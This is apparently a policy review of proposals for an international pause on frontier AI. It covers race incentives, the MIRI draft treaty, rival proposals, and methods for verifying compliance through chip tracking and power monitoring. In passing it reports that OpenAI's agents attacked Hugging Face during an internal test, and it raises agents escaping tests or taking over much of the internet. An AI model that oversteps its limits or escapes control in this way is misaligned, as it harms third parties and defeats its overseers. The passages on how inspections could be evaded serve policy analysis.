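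*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to a bleaker conclusion. Its players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The two-country game gives a similar result if each government assumes that its rival will race anyway and that its own racing adds no risk. Joint racing is then stable even if the loss from a catastrophe is a million instead of 1,000. Such a government would have to believe that its own restraint reduced the risk before warnings about the size of the disaster could change its mind.

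### The case for staying ahead

Many people in American politics and industry think the United States should try to win the AI race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the argument, AGI is achievable soon, other countries are racing for it or soon will be, and whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On this view, an authoritarian winner could make its form of government permanent and impose it on others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

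The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a related objection to the superintelligence statement, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

These are good reasons not to stop alone, but they are weaker against an agreement that also binds China. Even so, each government could reject a joint pause because it seemed to favour the other. The leader would give up more than the follower. Scher and colleagues concede that the US would give up its lead under their agreement. Chinese developers could continue until they reached the limit, while American ones waited. But China might object that the Americans would start the pause ahead, with far more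 chips. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then make two changes:

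- Joint racing falls from 2 to 1, because it increases the risks of war, misuse and loss of control.
- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the model or sabotage a data centre, and the winner might lose control of its own AI.

After these changes, a country gains nothing by breaking a joint pause, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, but this result depends on a tie between pausing together and racing alone, which are both worth 3. If racing alone were worth even slightly more, the prisoner's dilemma would return. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that verification and penalties could make restraint more attractive. These points support negotiating more than they support stopping first.

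### What countries would give up

A pause would delay medical and economic benefits, and some people would die as a result. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent 1% of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 600,000 deaths that it would have prevented. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. If a one-year pause reduced the chance of an event that kills 100 million people by one percentage point, it would save a million lives on average, but a reduction of only half a point would save 500,000, fewer than would be lost to the delay.

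Both inputs are guesses. How much a country loses by delaying also depends on what the pause allows. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. A country could therefore still get some of the benefits, especially since adoption of existing models is slow. But it would lose any treatment that only a more capable general system could have found.

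Investors would lose money too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for AI, and a data centre built for training can also run existing models. But companies are building partly because they expect to sell better models, and without them some of the capacity might never earn back its cost. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets. Investors who stand to lose money have a strong reason to lobby against a pause, although the money already spent is not in itself a reason to keep going. Announcing a pause early would at least let companies cancel projects before paying for them.

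Enforcing a pause would also give governments more power over their citizens. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do forbidden research, partly through interviews and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority and multilateral control as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

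This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is near and would give its owners overwhelming power. Supporters of racing make much the same assumption, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. A pause advocate who argues against racing by doubting that superintelligence would give such power cannot easily rely on the same claim to justify surveillance. The surveillance would also begin at once, even though the concentration of power might never happen.

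A pause could also protect today's leading companies from competition. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly benefit established firms. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much to train. A newcomer could not legally match it by the same method, while companies that already have much larger models could keep selling access to them.

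Newcomers could still build products on open-weight models, and governments could regulate prices or require the leading companies to give others access. A higher limit, near the current frontier, would leave more room for competition but would also let more developers reach the most dangerous capabilities that already exist.

### Building defences instead

Instead of stopping AI, governments could concentrate on protecting people from it, as Britain does with its biosecurity laboratory and the US does with its rules on synthetic DNA. Amir would also limit dangerous uses of AI. He argues that a pause requires trust that rivals lack, and prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, such as human approval for lethal force and crisis hotlines between major powers. These measures should be easier to agree on than a pause, but they are aimed at accidental war and would not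 stop a terrorist from making a pathogen or an AI agent from escaping a test.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, because attack may be much cheaper than defence for some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. Attackers might also get the new tools first, even where defenders could eventually win. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Sceptics can reasonably disagree, since this is a judgement about inventions that do not exist yet.

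Defences would also affect whether countries kept an agreement. Suppose that, in the higher-risk version of the two-country game, better defences reduced the harm from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 600. If both countries raced, each would lose 24 instead of 40. But a country that raced alone would gain 2 instead of losing 10, so each country would again do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Both would be safer without an agreement than before, but an agreement would need penalties to last.

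Governments could do both. Organisations that are slow to replace vulnerable equipment would be more likely to finish if attackers' tools stopped improving in the meantime.

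## What do the main proposals require?

The proposals, none of which has legal force, differ so much that a government could reject the strictest and still accept several others. The strictest is a draft treaty that would forbid nearly all new frontier models and put most AI chips under international inspection. The mildest would let companies keep training, but more slowly and under outside monitoring.

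### The MIRI draft agreement

The strictest and most detailed proposal is a draft by Scher and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in November 2025 and published a short guide, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), in May 2026. Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. They offer the draft's 15 articles as an example for negotiators to change, and describe many of the numbers as guesses.

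Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. For legal purposes, superintelligence would mean any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the detailed rules cover training, chips and research instead. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

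The table below lists three limits on training. The times assume that the chips work efficiently, and those in the 10^23 row are scaled from the other two rows.

| Training compute | What the limit means | Time to reach it with 16 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Above this, a developer needs approval | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further with more than this | 10 weeks | 17 minutes |
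| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Above that, the developer's government would report the run in advance to a new Coalition Technical Body and give the body's staff access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could halt a run that showed worrying capabilities. It could also make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

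The draft lets inspectors refuse approval for any reason. China could block a medium-sized American model just to help its own companies, and the United States could do the same to China. Fear of retaliation might restrain both countries, but negotiators would probably want a list of permitted reasons.

The chip rules support the training limits. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Someone who secretly trained on 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ceiling. Inside the facilities, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not check. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

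Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters, which looks optimistic even by Scher and colleagues' own estimates. In their appendix, they expect governments to register clusters of 100 H100s by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

Members would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders, so a country that wanted chips would have a reason to join.

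Some research would become illegal too, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the limits on compute. The restrictions would cover:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they significantly raised its capabilities or cut the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training across many small sites, which would make it easier to hide;
- more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

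The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general-purpose one.

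### Who would run the MIRI agreement?

An Executive Council would hold most of the power, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would set policy, appoint the technical body's Director-General and amend the agreement, but only when both countries agreed. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

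These vetoes would make joining safer for each country but would also protect it if it cheated. The council would need the consent of the United States or China to declare that country in breach or to order a surprise inspection of a suspicious site on its territory. Scher and colleagues' proposal therefore relies heavily on the two countries' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

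The council could amend the agreement for everyone, while countries outside it could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow but leave its membership to negotiation. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it does under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

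The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say they found no close precedent for this exit requirement.

### Why the ceiling is below existing models

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is probably less than 1% of what the largest training runs had used by the end of 2025. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above this ceiling. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, so they could not improve much.

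Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because developers can estimate it in advance. They chose a ceiling that they think is safe with the algorithms of 2025 and that leaves room for better ones. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years before the agreement took effect, 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP did at the start of that period. A ceiling set at the 2025 frontier would leave no room for such improvements.

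The low ceiling would forbid many models that are probably harmless. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times the permitted compute, and the models that worry governments most are far larger. Someone who thinks the danger begins at much higher levels of compute could reasonably prefer a higher ceiling, but it would leave less room for error if algorithms improved faster than expected.

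States have agreed before to give up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1991, the Soviet Union and the United States each agreed to remove more than 4,000 nuclear warheads from service. The AI agreement would be easier in that nobody would have to delete a model. But it would be harder in that private companies own the models and expect to make money from better ones, whereas governments owned the ships and warheads.

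### How the MIRI agreement could start

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments will not accept all this at once, and describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
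3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely.

Nothing has to stop until stage four, and the stages have no dates. For a pause to begin before 2030, the United States and China would have to finish the first three stages in about three years. They have made a small start with a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) praised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would cover part of stage two, but telling a rival about an accident is much easier than letting its inspectors into a data centre.

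### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI would forbid the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety. Its proposal, in a version dated October 2024, does not rely only on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model that used less compute would still count as more powerful in either of two cases:

- it has more than a trillion parameters, which are mostly weights;
- its developer expects it to be more capable than GPT-4.

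PauseAI's compute limit is ten times as high as MIRI's, but its rule could still be stricter because it also covers models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, however little compute their training uses. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, after three years a developer could match GPT-4 with about 4% of the original compute. The capability condition would be harder to enforce than a compute limit, because inspectors can count chips but would have to rely on the developer's own account of how capable it expected the model to be.

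PauseAI proposes a treaty that every UN member state would sign and a new agency would enforce. PauseAI compares this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would approve both the training and the release of models, and might review every training run for a model with more than about a billion parameters. That threshold would require it to check many models far smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

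The proposal does not say what would count as a guarantee of safety. No developer can guarantee safety today, so the rule would in practice be a ban. PauseAI accepts this, and thinks that if alignment is impossible, nobody should ever train such systems. It also wants strong democratic control over any systems that prove safe, but does not explain how a company or a one-party state would meet that condition.

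Asking all UN members to sign could also let a single government delay the treaty indefinitely, if the treaty needs every signature to take effect. PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately, starting with the United States or even California alone, but it doesn't expect them to hold back for long while others continue. The MIRI draft avoids needing every signature by starting with two countries, although it gives the others less influence.

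### A global cap and a conditional pause

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an earlier treaty based on a single global cap on compute. States would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute, prepare plans for emergencies, protect whistleblowers and negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. Their draft is now mainly of historical interest. MIRI's draft has a similar cap and adds the limits on research.

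In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder "conditional" treaty. Developers could continue to train models above a compute threshold, but auditors would examine the models and the company's security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

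The conditional treaty and PauseAI's proposal differ on who bears the burden of proof. PauseAI would make developers show that a model was safe before they trained it, while the conditional treaty would let them continue until the institutes found too much risk. Because today's tests are unreliable, this difference matters more than the exact threshold. Hardly any powerful model could pass PauseAI's test, but under the conditional treaty developers might go ahead with a dangerous one because nobody could prove the danger in time.

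GPT-6 Astra would have been a difficult case because OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks but released it with safeguards the company considered good enough. The institutes would have had to decide whether they agreed, probably under pressure from OpenAI and its government. A treaty that specified in advance which test results trigger a pause would make such pressure less effective, but that rule would be hard to write because the tests keep changing.

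### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, on limits that AI must never cross. It set a deadline of the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached an agreement.

The deadline for agreeing on red lines was ambitious. It allowed about 15 months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing their 1991 nuclear treaty. Missing the deadline is weak evidence that governments could not agree with more time.

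The call lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, but leaves governments to set the red lines. They could ban companies from releasing any model that helps people make biological weapons, which would allow training to continue as long as the safeguards worked. If they instead banned building a model with that ability, training could stop altogether, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Many governments might therefore support red lines in principle but disagree about a pause.

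### What the AI companies' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. The tools are meant to let the world slow down if it has to. The statement does not call for a slowdown yet or suggest a threshold for starting one.

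The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Their personal comments show they want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination might be necessary. He hoped companies would begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Sutskever thought only an international effort would work, and warned that a badly designed one could make things worse.

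The statement is evidence that many people inside these companies take the risk of runaway AI research seriously, even though a slowdown could cost them money. But signing it was easy because it didn't commit their employers to anything, and not all 1,386 signatories necessarily support a pause.

### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should start slowing down. Two things had persuaded him: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

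1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

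Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He also outlined a law for frontier companies, which would include a waiting period before they could use a much stronger model to help build its successors.

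He thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. Today's models would give them plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But American companies would lose their lead of about six months during a delay of that length, unless China slowed down too.

Amodei hopes to avoid the problem by holding China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and better protecting American models from theft and copying. These measures might preserve the lead, but they could make China less willing to take the third step.

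The first step has advanced furthest. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same. But evaluators can only observe and report, so this step alone does not slow development. The second step would set the limits, but Amodei did not specify a rate of progress or a trigger. Companies would also need legal protection, because competition law often bars rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

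### Supporters who disagree with each other

Several of Amodei's rivals quickly backed him but had different plans. Sam Altman did not think companies needed to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, supported independent auditors but also wanted open-source models to thrive, and did not want a few organisations to control AI. His support for auditors may conflict with his support for open-source models, since auditors could not get a dangerous open-weight model withdrawn.

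Musk wrote that "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding releases would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. It also would not stop companies from using unreleased models to build better ones.

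Other critics distrust the people making the offer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the current race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would choose the embedded evaluators and suggests that the companies may be trying to prevent government regulation.

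A company's stake in a rule is a reason to have governments choose the evaluators and set the limits, though the rule may still be a good one. Amodei's later outline for a law would partly give them these roles.

### Is pacing enough?

Some critics think Amodei would slow AI far too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

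Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tried to measure the effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model gave these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
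| Waiting 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes, generously, that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The second assumes that Anthropic continued its experiment throughout a period of rapid progress. By contrast, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training its next model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research would continue.

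These figures are very uncertain, and they come from a group that expects AI to automate research soon. If progress depends more on large training runs than the group assumed, delaying a run would have a bigger effect. Still, comparing the measures suggests that a pause on training alone would achieve little if companies could continue their research.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan is stricter than Amodei's, but it needs much less agreement at the start than MIRI's. Its weakness is that the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether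 China would respond.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei expects a shorter delay to help a great deal, and relies more on careful work inside companies. Neither can prove his estimate, but a government deciding how much to give up for China's cooperation has to choose between them.

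### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What would stop | What triggers it | Who decides | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research | Compute, or the type of research | A council of the United States and China | Final limits, other council members and dates |
| PauseAI | Training of general models more powerful than GPT-4 | Size, compute or expected capability | A new international agency | What would guarantee safety |
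| Miotti and Wasil | Development above a global cap | Compute | States, then a new agency | The agency's design |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Projects with unacceptable risks | Audits above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | How much risk is acceptable |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Anything that crosses an agreed line | Governments would choose | Governments | The red lines |
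| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | None | Nobody yet | When and how to slow down |
| Amodei | Nothing; companies would advance more slowly | None in the three steps | Companies, then governments | How much to slow down |

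## How could countries check that others had stopped?

To check that a country had paused, inspectors would have to count the world's AI chips, find out what the declared chips are doing, and look for undeclared sites. A government that wanted to cheat would target whichever check it was most likely to get past. An inspection system is therefore only about as reliable as its weakest check, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

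Inspectors could start counting chips now if governments let them in. They could also check what declared chips are doing, but they would have to see a lot of secret information because the tools to protect it are not ready. Hidden sites are the hardest problem, and smaller ones are harder to find.

### Counting the chips

A count would begin with the manufacturers, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could then work in four steps:

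1. They collect production records from the factories and work out how many chips exist.
2. They use sales records to trace the chips to their owners.
3. They visit the owners' data centres, count the chips and compare the totals.
4. They follow each new chip by its serial number from the factory to the scrapyard, and use cameras and surprise visits to make sure that installed chips stay where they are.

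*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades each method by how ready it is to use. Tracking shipments and inspecting data centres both got the highest grade, which means they face no technical obstacle. Chips that report their own location got the lowest, which is for methods that do not yet have a working prototype. Such a chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far the chip was from each server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity.

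Public information already accounts for most frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Governments could probably do better, since they can force companies to disclose their records.

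American records will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips made in China, so inspectors would also need access to the factories there to count them.

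### Finding out what declared chips are doing

The simplest way to show that a chip is not training anything is to switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback if other checks fail, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But a pause would leave existing models in use, so many chips would stay on, and inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

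One method, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The operator declares every large job, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results roughly match. The inspectors then add up the computation used by the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. The computation left unaccounted for must be too small for a forbidden training run.

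Whether the amount of unexplained computing is small enough depends on the limit. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors could not explain 1% of that, the unexplained computing would be about 13 times the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations, but less than 3% of the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

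Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips use. Training repeats a cycle of calculation and updating, which gives a chip's power use a recognisable pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single H200 chip. Its software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The paper then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but did less well against the fourth.

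*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to detect training from a whole data centre's power use, tested on modelled readings. The detector caught most disguised long training runs within a day, though one kind of disguise made it less effective. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's electric current against the work its operator has declared, using measurements from one H200.

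These results are promising, but they come from a single chip in a laboratory, and the method may work less well in a data centre run by a government that wants to cheat. If the 3% error rate held for 100,000 chips, each round of measurements would misclassify 3,000 of them. Repeating the measurements would remove random errors, but not errors that an unusual program causes every time. Baker and colleagues regard this kind of classification as a supplement to other checks, because it cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. It would be more useful in a data centre whose operator had agreed to do no training.

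Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It would work well against frontier training, since one group of 128 H100s would need about 300 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. But the same group could reach the MIRI ceiling in less than eight months.

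Inspectors could also monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on that link that would store time-stamped digital fingerprints of all the traffic. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work, but inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared work was legal.

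Chips could also keep records of their own activity. Some already have security features that let only approved basic software run, and Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could sign a record of each job. This would give inspectors the most detailed information of any method, but they would have to trust chips that sit in a rival's data centre and that a rival's companies may have designed. Such features have been broken before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If existing chips proved too easy to tamper with, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

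A separate, tamper-proof processor next to each chip might be easier to secure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends this for international agreements, and the counters already inside chips for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. Research funding has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024.

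### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to work out how small a secret data centre would have to be for other countries to miss it. Reasoning mainly from cooling, they concluded that outsiders can probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if its owner does nothing to hide it.

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could stand out in satellite images because it would have a row of cooling towers beside an unusually small building. The chips draw about 10 megawatts of electricity and turn it into heat. Removing that much heat requires large water-cooling equipment, which makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

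Smaller sites look ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with standard air conditioning.

The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

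Electricity records become less helpful at about the same size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Investigators could check a list of that length, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar way. A site with 100 H100s draws only about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much. An owner who generated electricity on site would not appear in a utility's records.

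The figure of 10,000 rests on limited evidence, from one open-source program tested on known data centres. The program found all the large ones, but that does not show how often it would mistake a warehouse for a data centre, which matters to inspectors searching a whole country. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but they do not publish what they can do. Cooling and electricity also reveal how much power a site uses rather than how much computing it does. As chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt site will hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

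Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They give only a rough upper limit, the number of missing chips, which is about a million. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

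### What could a hidden site train?

Koopmanschap and Barten write in their summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a training run needs a certain amount of computation, and a cheat can reach that amount by using fewer chips for longer. Whether a pause is enforceable therefore depends on how long a site too small to find would take to exceed the limit.

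At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. The times given earlier for the MIRI draft are shorter because they are based on each chip working about two and a half times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for larger sites.

| H100s | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI ceiling) | Time to 10^25 FLOP (PauseAI threshold) | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
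|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Nothing | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 100 | A container with air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like a supermarket's | 29 days | 10 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers by a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |

Satellites could not enforce a ceiling as strict as MIRI's, because a site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month and looks much like any other commercial building. The draft would therefore put every group of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. This rule depends on a nearly complete count of the chips and on people willing to report missing ones.

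A limit near the frontier would be much easier to enforce. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find, would need four years to match the computing power used to train Grok 4, and might not finish before the pause ended. A site with 100,000 H100s would need only five months, but it would be hard to hide for that long. Two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a higher limit of 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach.

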